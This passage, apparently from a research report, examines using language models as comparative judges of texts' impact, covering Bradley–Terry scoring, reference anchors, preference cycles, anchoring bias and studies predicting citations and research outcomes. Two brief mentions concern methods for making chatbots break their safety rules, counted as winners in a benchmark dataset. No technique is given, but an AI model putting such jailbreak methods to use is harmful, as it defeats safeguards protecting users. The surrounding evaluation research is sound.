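The ratings in this experiment were of feelings about money, not the impact of texts. People's feelings don't grow in proportion to money either, so a low exponent was not necessarily a mistake, whereas a score for hours saved should double when the hours double. The prompts also stated each sum, which makes it easy to space the ratings evenly when the sums are side by side. A judge comparing two texts first has to work out how large each effect is. The experiment is a good reason to try comparison, but it doesn't show how much comparison would improve impact scores.

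Seeing other items may help a judge even when it has to give a number. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, tested six setups for a judge scoring answers to everyday questions. The best setup showed the judge eight randomly chosen example answers without scores. But the "correct" scores were the quality levels another model had aimed for when writing the answers, and no person had confirmed them.

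*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites a 2017 study by Carlson and Montgomery in which human raters' pairwise comparisons measured qualities of texts more reliably than experts' direct ratings did. According to the paper, researchers studying language models have often tried one method without properly testing it against the other.

### Letting the references supply the scale

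A scoring method can separate two jobs that a pointwise judge does at once, which are deciding how much of something an item has and deciding what number that deserves. *Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?* (2026) describes a clear version, called anchored comparative rating. The ADOS-2 is an assessment for autism in which a clinician leads a child through set activities and scores particular behaviours. For each behaviour, the method works like this:

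1. A program picks three reference children whom clinicians have already scored, one for each score level.
2. The model reads the evidence about these children in random order, without their scores, and then the evidence about the new child.
3. For each reference child, it answers only whether the new child shows fewer difficulties, about the same, or more.
4. The clinicians' scores for the reference children turn these answers into a score.

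The model never handles the clinicians' scale, so it can't stretch or squeeze it.

Similarly, in the tenant example, the housing advisers' references placed the reply between +10 and +40. To place it more precisely within that range, the judge needs either more references or repeated comparisons, and a way to combine the results.

### From wins to a position

The usual way is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a position on a line and assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the distance between them:

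P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ) + exp(*s*ⱼ))

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the two positions, and exp(*s*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *s*. Two items at the same position each win half the time. An item wins 73% of the time when it is one unit ahead, 88% when it is two units ahead, and 95% when it is three units ahead.

Suppose three references sit at positions 0, 1 and 2. The judge compares a new item ten times with each, alternating which text comes first because judges often favour one place in the prompt. The new item wins 9 comparisons against the lowest reference, 6 against the middle one and 3 against the highest, for a total of 18. Its best-fitting position is the one at which the formula also predicts 18 wins:

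| Reference | Position | Observed wins out of 10 | Predicted wins if the new item is at 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Middle | 1 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Highest | 2 | 3 | 3.7 |

The formula puts the new item at about 1.47, the position that best fits all three results together. Taken separately, the results would have put it at 2.20, 1.41 and 1.15.

Suppose the references are texts known to have saved their readers 1, 10 and 100 hours. Their positions are then the base-10 logarithms of those hours, so the new item's position of 1.47 corresponds to 10^1.47, or roughly 30 hours saved.

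With 30 comparisons, the standard error of the position is about 0.4, which gives that figure a 95% range of roughly 5 to 180 hours. With 300 comparisons in the same proportions, the range would narrow to about 17 to 52 hours. Both ranges are too narrow if the comparisons aren't independent, and repeated runs of one judge tend to share the same mistakes.

The estimate of 30 hours also assumes that judged position matches the logarithm of value, which isn't guaranteed. Positions of 0, 1 and 2 mean that the judge picks the 10-hour text over the 1-hour text only 73% of the time. A judge that easily recognises a tenfold difference might pick it 95% of the time, which would put the two texts three units apart instead of one.

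The judge can compare the references with one another to establish their positions. Suppose the 1-hour, 10-hour and 100-hour texts come out at 0, 1 and 3. A new item at position 2 is then halfway between the 10-hour and 100-hour texts. Interpolating between them on a logarithmic scale gives about 32 hours, whereas raising 10 to the power of 2 would give 100. Interpolation still assumes that the scale is even between neighboring references, and only further references could test that.

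The judge in this example only chose between texts, which determines their relative positions but not the unit, since adding 5 to every position would leave all the predicted wins unchanged. The unit, hours, comes entirely from the references. If their owner had valued the same three texts at 1, 10 and 100 euros, the same 30 comparisons would have given a score of 30 euros. Any error in the references' values therefore carries over into the score, however good the judge is.

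Harmful texts need separate treatment because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. The set must include references that did harm, and the score must be interpolated directly between the values of the nearest references. For instance, a reply halfway between the housing advisers' 0 and +10 would get +5. If a new item loses to every reference or beats them all, the formula has no finite best answer, because moving the item further out always improves the fit. The result should then be given as "below the lowest reference" or "above the highest".

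### Choosing the references

People often compare chatbots by measuring them all against one fixed model, usually a very strong one. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is a good choice. Five judge models compared every pair of answers from 22 models to each of the 750 prompts in the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark, over 850,000 comparisons in all. This gave a full ranking of the models for each judge. The researchers then used each of the 22 models in turn as the fixed model, or anchor, and checked how well a ranking based only on comparisons with the anchor matched the full one.

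Models from the middle of the ranking made the best anchors, and the strongest and weakest models made the worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using the mid-level model Gemma 3 27B as the anchor gave a ranking that correlated with the full one at 0.957, where 1 is a perfect match. Using OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, gave a correlation of 0.818. o3 was also the worst anchor for reproducing a ranking based on human votes.

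This is because o3 nearly always won. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so two-thirds of the comparisons did not distinguish the other models from one another. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if they get different results against the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share for any anchor.

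They then worked out how many prompts it takes to show that one model is better than another, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm:

| How often the better model comes out ahead on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | All prompts needed, o3 Mini as anchor | All prompts needed, o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
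| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

The benchmark's 750 prompts are too few to distinguish the most closely matched models, even with the best anchor. A test that also uses how clearly each model won needs fewer prompts, but still about 930 with an average anchor.

The choice of anchor mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Agreement with the human ranking differed by 0.18 between the best and worst of the five judges, and by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst anchors for a given judge.

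The anchors in this study were models, each with 750 answers, rather than single texts. Applying the result to reference items is therefore an inference, though the Bradley–Terry formula supports it. The information in one comparison is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the new item wins, so it is greatest when the two items are evenly matched. A reference three units away gives less than a fifth as much information as an evenly matched one, so it takes five or six times as many comparisons to place the new item with the same precision. At five units, it takes almost 40 times as many. For example, a judge asked whether a reply about a rent increase will do more good than the discovery of penicillin will choose penicillin every time, so its answers don't help place the reply on the scale.

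"Mediocre" here means mediocre among the items being scored. Someone scoring only excellent policy briefs needs references that are about as good as those briefs. If impacts range from a saved minute to a saved life, no single reference is close to every item, so the judge needs several references ordered by impact. It can start with the middle one and move up or down depending on the result. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tournament for chatbots based on this principle. Adding a 64th model to a leaderboard takes 6 opponents instead of 63, and in the paper's tests the rankings were nearly as good as those from having every model play all the others.

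A small trial can also identify poor anchors before the main run. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used 10 prompts and as few as three competing models to predict fairly well which anchors would be informative on the full benchmark. For impact scoring, one could similarly compare a few new texts with each candidate reference and drop any reference that always wins or always loses, unless it marks the top or bottom of the scale.

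### When the comparisons go in a circle

Putting items on a line assumes that the judge's choices are consistent with each other. If it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, no set of positions can reproduce all three choices. A judge that tossed a coin each time would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles.

Good judges do much better than that. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare chatbots' answers, its preferences were inconsistent in this way in about 4% to 8% of cases, most often when the three chatbots were about equally good. The rate for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was 21% to 23%, close to what coin-tossing would give. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 when judging long answers to questions.

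A low average rate of cycles can hide documents on which a judge is much less consistent. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On average, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, but between 33% and 67% of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the quality judged. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so a document can have a cycle even if the judge is consistent on nearly all of them. But for one judge, 30.4% of the triples in the worst document were cycles, which is more than chance would produce. Gupta and Kumar also tried methods that reverse a few verdicts to remove the cycles, but the repaired rankings agreed with human ones no better than simple win counts did.

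Some cycles occur because the judge's verdict depends on which text it reads first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the two texts were swapped, and at most 1.7% of the remaining triples in any group were cycles. Some groups were small, and even a group of 117 triples with no cycles is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%. Order doesn't explain every cycle, because Xu and colleagues still found some among the GPT-4 Turbo verdicts that didn't change when the texts were swapped.

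None of these studies asked about impact, where there is a further reason to expect cycles. Impact depends on several things at once, and a judge may weigh them differently from one pair to the next. Take three invented texts for tenants:

| Text | Benefit to each reader | Number of readers | Chance that a reader acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a reply that explains how to stop an unlawful lock-out | Highest | Lowest | Middle |
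| B: a guide to challenging a rent increase | Middle | Highest | Lowest |
| C: a reminder to photograph a flat before moving in | Lowest | Middle | Highest |

A judge that picks whichever text is ahead in more columns will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each choice sounds reasonable. But expected impact is the product of the three quantities, so each text gets a single number, and ranking by that number can't produce a cycle. If a judge still produces cycles after seeing each pair in both orders, it is probably not estimating expected impact.

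Research on moral choices suggests that this is a real danger. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presented models with pairs of short stories about wrongdoing and found that their decisions often did not fit any single ranking of moral principles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a stricter test, which the Bradley–Terry model always passes. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C at least 70% of the time. Every language model tested broke this rule more often than chance would explain on every dataset, including one of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Several rankings predicted the models' choices better than one did.

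Bradley–Terry positions don't show such conflicts. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, the model gives all three the same position, as if the judge had found them equal. Anyone using the positions should therefore also compare predicted wins with observed ones, as in the table for the 1.47 item, where the differences were under one win each, well within chance for ten comparisons.

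Cycles also make a single reference risky. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots by their win rates against one fixed opponent, using each of the 20 as the opponent in turn. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same place in every ranking. Comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting the Bradley–Terry model brought the ranking closer to one based on human votes. The gain was modest once Xu and colleagues had corrected for judges' preference for long answers, with the rank correlation rising from 95.0% to 96.4%.

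Obvious changes to the prompt don't reliably reduce cycles. In the same study, giving the judge a checklist made cycles slightly rarer, but asking it to reason step by step or allowing it to declare a tie made them more common.

*TrustJudge* (2025) also counts it as an inconsistency if a judge finds A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. For impact, these judgments may be sensible. If three replies save 10, 12 and 14 hours, a judge could find each "about the same" as the next and still notice the difference between the first and the last. A scoring method that accepts "about the same" as an answer should treat it as "within some distance" rather than "equal".

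### Showing the judge a reference's score

One way to save effort is to put a reference item and its score in the prompt and ask for the new item's score directly. This gives the judge an example of what a 4 looks like, but the number in the prompt can also shift its answer.

While building a judge for a financial adviser chatbot, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) noticed that adding one example of an answer worth 4 points changed the scores of unrelated answers. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, they tested five judges on a scale from 1 to 5, with and without a reference answer to the same question. When the reference had a score between 1 and 4, three of the judges tended to give the new answer a similar score. A reference with a score of 5 changed 35% to 49% of the scores but gave some of the best agreement with human ratings.

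A changed score can therefore be a better one. The reference answers also differed in origin, since the full-mark ones came with the benchmarks and language models wrote the weaker ones on request. Li and colleagues recommend using full-mark references, but this advice doesn't apply to impact. An impact scale has no full mark, because some other text could always do more good than the reference did.

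Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, studied a related case, in which the judge sees an earlier score for the text it is rating. They told eight judges that each of 20 texts was a revision and gave an earlier score, which was actually chosen at random from scores below the pass mark of 4 out of 5. Seven judges lowered their ratings. Ratings fell most for Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 0.71 points on average. They fell by 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and hardly changed for Llama 3.3 70B.

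For one text, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 without the added information and 4.36 with it, and the drop was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The presence of a low score, or of the note about an earlier attempt that came with it, seems to have been enough to cause the drop. On another text, a warning to ignore the earlier score left the drop about as large as before, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it from 0.43 to 0.63 points. The warning did help in a separate test, where GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories and saw a wrong earlier label. These results are a reason not to rely on an instruction such as "use the example's score only as a guide", although the tests did not use reference items.

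There is also evidence that adding a scored example makes little difference. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, gave judges 1,753 questions with four answers each and counted how often the best answer got the highest score. Adding one scored example from a different question raised accuracy from 71.7% to between 72.4% and 73.8%. A bad answer worked slightly better as the example than a good one. When they averaged eight scorings of each answer, accuracy was about 81.5% with or without the example.

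This test was unlikely to show how references help, because picking the best of four answers requires only ranking them correctly, and the ranking stays the same if every score is 10 points too high. The example's score also came from a judge model, so it added no outside information about what a good answer is worth.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) shows the difference between scale and order more clearly. Models that marked physics essays without examples were too strict. When the prompt included example essays with their marks, the models' marks came much closer to the human ones overall. But the models still did not agree with the human markers about which essays were better. For five models, the correlation between the two rankings was between −0.02 and 0.11, where 0 means no relationship. The human marks were also noisy,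 which limits how high any correlation could be.

A judge's scores can have a believable average and spread without indicating which text is better. In impact scoring, the references could make scores look well calibrated even when the judge's comparisons are wrong. Checking the comparisons requires texts with trusted labels or observed outcomes.

When the references' scores are needed only for the final conversion, as in anchored comparative rating, the simplest way to stop them from biasing the model's judgments is to leave them out of the prompt. The model might still recognise a famous reference, such as a landmark scientific paper, and judge it by its reputation.

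### When people disagree about the references

Scoring an output this way requires knowing what the references are worth. NunoSempere's experiment shows how uncertain those values can be. Six researchers compared 15 documents in pairs, stating how many times as valuable one document was as the other. The documents ranged from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding text of information theory.

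The researchers mostly agreed on the order, with a few clear exceptions, such as one researcher's own post, which he thought was quite valuable and others did not. But they disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some documents were than others. For Fin Moorhouse, the most valuable document was worth about 126,000 times (10^5.1) as much as the least valuable. For Gavin Leech, the figure was about 4 trillion (10^12.6). If each had supplied the values for a ladder of references, the same judge making the same comparisons would have produced very different scores.

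Individual researchers' estimates were also sometimes inconsistent. Misha Yagudin's estimates along one chain of documents implied that the last was worth 400 times as much as the first (2 × 100 × 2), but when comparing the two directly, Yagudin estimated 33 times. The app sorted the documents during the comparisons and skipped any comparison that could have produced a cycle, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. The orderings may therefore look more consistent than the researchers' opinions were.

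The paper *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* served as the reference, with a value of 1 for everyone. NunoSempere chose it partly because its value seemed to be near the middle, which fits the later findings about anchors. But fixing its value hid any disagreement about the paper, which showed up in the values of the other 14 documents instead. NunoSempere suggested using several reference points.

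Some of the spread probably came from the set-up. The researchers worked quickly, and the documents were unusually varied. Some researchers were also unsure whether "value" meant all the good associated with a document or only the good that would not have happened without it, which is what expected impact requires. Housing advisers comparing ten replies about evictions, with a stated baseline and a set period, would probably agree much more closely.

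One reader of the results said they had little intuition for the impact of a piece of research without thinking about it deeply. The reader thought most of that impact depends on whether a few specific things happen, such as a funder making a different decision because of a report. NunoSempere suggested having people first make their estimates consistent, then discuss them, and only then combine them. Discussion can reveal facts that some people had missed, but it can also give the most persuasive person too much influence.

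The score should show any disagreement that remains. In the worked example, the new item was at 1.47 and the references were worth 1, 10 and 100 hours. Suppose half the panel thinks the highest reference saved 1,000 hours. Interpolating between the references then puts the new item at about 87 hours instead of 30. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to choose between the two figures. The panel could report both, or find out how many hours the highest reference actually saved.

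## How often do predicted impacts match what happened?

When two research papers differ widely in later citations, a language model trained on past papers can pick the more cited one about 80% of the time. Models do much worse at rating ideas one at a time or matching experts' opinions of work that nobody has carried out. There is little comparable evidence about everyday text such as advice to tenants.

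### Why most of the evidence comes from research

Checking a prediction requires a record of what happened. If a tenant asks a model for advice about her flat, the conversation doesn't record what she did afterwards. Research papers, however, have publication dates, public citation counts and often tables of results, so a researcher can collect thousands of outcomes without tracking individual people.

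The dates matter because the judge's training text may already show how a paper turned out. Any current model would give a high rating to the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but that rating would come from memory because the training text is full of references to the paper. To test prediction, researchers can use papers that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, the known date when its training text ends. If the model can search for literature, the search must exclude anything published after that date.

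### Which paper will get more citations?

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model called Scientific Judge to compare papers by their likely citations. They define the potential impact of a paper *p* as

*I*(*p*) = Σ E[*c*ₜ(*p*)]

where *c*ₜ(*p*) is the number of new citations in year *t* after publication, and the sum runs over all future years. This resembles the first term of the formula for expected impact, with citations as the value. It has no baseline, so a paper gets full credit for a result that a rival group would have published a month later. The training labels are also simpler than the formula, since they use the count each paper actually had when the researchers collected the data.

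The training set contains 696,758 pairs of papers from 2024 or earlier. Both papers in a pair come from the same subfield and about the same time. Without that matching, the judge could score well by picking older papers, which have had longer to collect citations, or papers from fields where citations are more common. The judge reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, reasons about them and picks one. In training it gets a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one.

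For a mid-sized open model, Qwen3-30B, the results were:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the same period as the training set | 728 | 66.3% | 80.6% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 514 | 71.6% | 78.2% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 87.7% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 45.0% | 71.2% |

On the first test, the best model without this training was Gemini 3 Pro, at 75.7%. A larger trained model, built on Qwen2.5-32B, reached 83.7%.

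The 2025 papers are the fairest test of prediction. Training added 6.6 points on them, less than half the gain on the first test, but the final accuracy was nearly as high. Those papers had been out for a year at most, so the test measures early attention. A paper that the field ignores for five years and then builds on would count as a loser. The papers may also not all be new to the base model, which dates from July 2025 and could have been trained on some of the earlier ones.

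The first test used only pairs with a wide citation gap, in which the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. The conference test was even easier because Tong and colleagues kept only the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions. The median difference in reviewers' scores was 6.1 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Someone choosing which of two decent proposals to fund faces a harder comparison. If accuracy followed the Bradley–Terry curve, a judge that was right 80.6% of the time would be right about 67% of the time on pairs half as far apart.

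Tong and colleagues' scoring method also affects how to interpret the scores before training. They show the model each pair of papers twice, with the order swapped, and give credit only if it picks the right paper both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. The smallest model in the study, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 7.0% before training and 72.1% after. Poor judgment of papers can't by itself explain a score so far below chance. The model probably kept choosing the same position or gave unusable answers, and much of its improvement probably came from learning to answer consistently. Some of the 14-point gain for Qwen3-30B may have the same cause.

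The judge's training carried over to other fields, but unevenly. When Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B only on computer science papers, its average accuracy across all fields rose from 66.3% to 70.5%, but its accuracy on mathematics fell from 70.5% to 63.9%. They also used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker.

### Which idea will work better?

Citations depend on fame and fashion as well as merit. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) predict benchmark results, which depend less on fame and fashion. Their system takes descriptions of two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and predicts which one will perform better on more benchmarks.

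The methods and results came from conference papers. Both methods in a pair come from the same paper, because results from different papers may depend on different settings. Pairs that tied or had fewer than three benchmarks were excluded. Each of the 1,585 test pairs includes at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of the GPT-4.1 model used in the study. Sixteen students checked the pairs against the original papers over four rounds, and the rate of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

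GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before further training, even with a search tool that fetched and summarised earlier papers. After training on 6,000 older pairs, it scored 77%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about the same as GPT-4.1 did before that training. Wen and colleagues call these low scores no better than guessing, but they too count a pair as wrong if the answer changes with the order, so the models may have done better than guessing. For example, a model that answered consistently on 70% of pairs would have to be right on 74% of those to score 52%.

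Training the model to write out its reasoning before the verdict did not help, leaving accuracy at about 48%. The most accurate version gave only a verdict. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning used for training was poor, because it came from a model whose accuracy was close to chance. The result weakens the case for trusting a judge's score because it comes with a written rationale.

A system could do well on this kind of test by always picking the newer idea, because papers usually report that their own new method beats the older ones. To check for this, Wen and colleagues split the pairs by whether the newer idea had won, and accuracy was similar in both groups. They also added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which made little difference.

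In a broader and less reassuring check, a language model proposed hundreds of features that the system might be relying on, such as a more specialised method or a more detailed description, and 289 were common enough to test. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% of the time when it had less. Wen and colleagues describe the system as robust, and 68.5% is still well above chance. But the system seems to rely on how an idea looks, so it may miss ideas that look good but fail, which a funder most needs to catch.

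The comparison with human experts is the study's best-known result but one of its weakest, because it covers only 45 pairs. Twenty-five researchers in language technology took part. Five of them judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on each judgment. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the 95% range for the system's accuracy runs from about 50% to 78%. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were in, raises the human score to 27 pairs (60%).

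There was also little agreement among the experts to aggregate. An individual expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people answered by tossing coins. Nine minutes may be too short to form a view about an unfamiliar method, but most of these experts had published on the topic they were judging, and many proposals probably get less time.

The last test used ideas that had never appeared online. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. The system picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. This is the cleanest test in the study because the system could get little help from memory or from patterns in published papers, but it is too small to show whether the 77% accuracy holds for ideas like these.

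Gong and colleagues, a different group from the makers of E2Sim, reported a similar pattern in March 2026: tuned models did better than both panels and untuned models. These results suggest that a model needs training on past outcomes to predict new ones well, and that asking a general-purpose chatbot for a prediction misses much of what it could learn from such training. However, both larger studies trained and tested models on the same kind of outcome, and nobody has a comparable set of 6,000 past outcomes for legal advice or policy memos.

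### When a judge misses what the record shows

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) tested a general-purpose judge against later publications. Llama 3.3 70B produced 200 research ideas on ten machine learning topics. For half of them it worked from an existing paper and searched the related literature, and for the other half it was given only the name of the topic. The judge, Qwen3-32B, then rated all the ideas from 1 to 10.

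To find out what became of the ideas, Jiang compared them with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. A program turned each idea and each paper into a list of numbers representing its subject, and counted the two as a match if the lists were similar enough. Each paper had an impact score:

*h* = 0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue

Citations are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most cited paper in the collection. Venue is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea gets the score of its best match, or 0 if it matches nothing.

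| | With literature search | Topic name only |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Judge's rating of expected impact | 7.87 | 8.17 |
| Judge's rating of novelty | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| Ideas that matched a later paper | 81% | 42% |
| Average score from later papers | 0.297 | 0.119 |

The judge rated two sets of ideas almost equally on overall quality, although their later scores differed by a factor of 2.5. When it rated expected impact directly, it gave higher scores to the set that did worse. One idea for a game-theoretic framework scored 8.0 and matched nothing, while a narrower idea about making image generators more efficient scored 7.33 and matched a paper with 53 citations.

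Among ideas that came from literature searches, the judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the later scores: −0.29 for novelty, −0.22 for impact and +0.25 for feasibility. A rank correlation of −0.29 accounts for about 8% of the variation in the order. For ideas that came from a topic name alone, none of the correlations was statistically significant. So the ratings were a poor guide to later publications, but the evidence that higher novelty ratings mean lower impact is weak.

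Most of the factor of 2.5 comes from a difference in how many ideas matched anything. Among the ideas that matched, the average scores were about 0.37 and 0.28, a much smaller gap. The median score for the literature-search ideas was 0.403, almost exactly what a paper gets for appearing at a leading conference with hardly any citations. The impact score therefore depends heavily on whether somebody published a similar paper at a good conference.

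An idea can also fail to match for reasons unrelated to its value. Nobody may have tried it within 30 months, or the paper may lie outside the ten topics. A paper that carries out the same idea in different terms may not look similar enough. An idea that would open a new direction has nothing to match until someone pursues it. The score therefore penalizes originality, which could produce a negative correlation with novelty even if the judge rated novelty perfectly. Jiang acknowledges this bias and accepts it in order to measure whether ideas anticipate real trends.

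The problem is worse for expected impact, which subtracts what would have happened anyway. If another group published nearly the same idea a year later, that is good evidence that the field would have had the idea without the model. Jiang's method gives an idea the most credit when much of its impact would likely have happened anyway.

Matching can also be too generous. The similarity measure mostly reflects topic, and nearly all machine-learning texts score between 0.91 and 0.98 on it. Jiang set the threshold at 0.96. The literature search kept its advantage at every threshold tested, but at 0.93, where almost every idea matched something, the advantage shrank to a factor of 1.1, while at 0.965 it grew to 3.8. Even when a match is close, the idea is credited with the citations of a paper whose authors had to make the idea work.

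The model that wrote the ideas could also have been trained on six months of the papers it was supposed to anticipate, because the papers start in June 2023 and its knowledge cutoff was December 2023. One of Jiang's main examples of a successful idea matched IP-Adapter, released in August 2023 as a tool for controlling image generators. Both sets of ideas came from the same model, so this overlap doesn't by itself explain the difference between them, though the literature search may have helped the model use that training data.

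*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison with a later cutoff. It had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches and expected success. It tested how well models write ideas, and a model could be better at recognising a promising approach than at thinking of one. It shares the weakness of treating the community's actual choices as the standard.

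### Agreeing with experts

When there are no outcomes yet, researchers often use expert opinion instead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

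A model wrote the 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the discussion, agreement rose to 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence.

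The final benchmark has 92 pairs. For each, one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. To estimate how well other people would do, Baig and colleagues drew scores at random from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person, and checked which proposal scored higher. The 77% is human agreement on pairs that the researchers had selected for being clear. Agreement is 83% in cases where one other person had scored both proposals, but these cover just 50 of the pairs.

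Most of the other models performed at about chance, including some that lead on other benchmarks. With 92 pairs, each model's margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5's lead is uncertain. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The models seem to have favored proposals that answered the question closely, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question improved accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

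Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models and not others. Baig and colleagues concluded from the models' written explanations that the models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. Similarly, if a single person chose and valued the reference items, the judge might learn that person's tastes and apply them to texts where they are irrelevant.

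On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, but the four other models compared did not improve consistently with more effort.

A larger difficulty is that nobody carried out the proposals. A judge that agrees with experts can save them time, but its agreement is evidence about impact only to the extent that the experts are right. Suppose the experts pick the better project 60% of the time, like the best experts in Wen and colleagues' study. A judge that agreed with them 77% of the time, and disagreed at random, would be right about 55% of the time. Such a judge could look nearly as good as a human expert but be of little use for predicting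 results.

People's early judgments of research ideas change once somebody has carried the ideas out. In a 2024 study, more than 100 language technology researchers rated model-written research ideas as more novel than ideas by experts. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from both sources. Each researcher received an idea at random, worked on it for more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

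Scores for the model-written ideas fell much more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model-written ideas lost their early lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. Human reviewers who read only a proposal had missed weaknesses that the experiments revealed. A language model trained to reproduce their ratings of the proposals would have learned the same mistake.

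A model that is poor at judging proposals in advance may still do good research. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments on eight machine-learning problems while a separate agent ran them and reported the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). But it could see what each experiment found before choosing the next. A judge scoring a proposal gets no such feedback, so a model's success at this kind of research is weak evidence that it can forecast impact well.

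### What the studies count as impact

These accuracy figures look comparable, but they measure success at different tasks.

| Study | The better item is the one that... | Main weakness as a measure of impact |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | has more citations | Fame and fashion raise citations, and use outside research may leave none |
| Wen and colleagues | wins on more benchmarks | A method can win on benchmarks and have no users |
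| Jiang | resembles a later paper with citations or a place at a leading conference | Other people may have had the idea anyway |
| Baig and colleagues | a confident expert prefers | Nobody has tried either proposal |

A judge trained to predict only citations or only benchmark results would undervalue some contributions. A small improvement to a widely used program might win on every benchmark and save people thousands of hours, yet get few citations because its users don't write papers. A careful paper showing that a popular method doesn't work might get hundreds of citations without winning on any benchmark.

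None of the four measures accounts for harm. Citation counts can't fall below zero, and a paper may be cited often because others keep pointing out its mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' data, a method for breaking chatbots' safety rules gets credit for breaking them more often. Counting that as positive impact would require knowing that the method helped defenders more than attackers.

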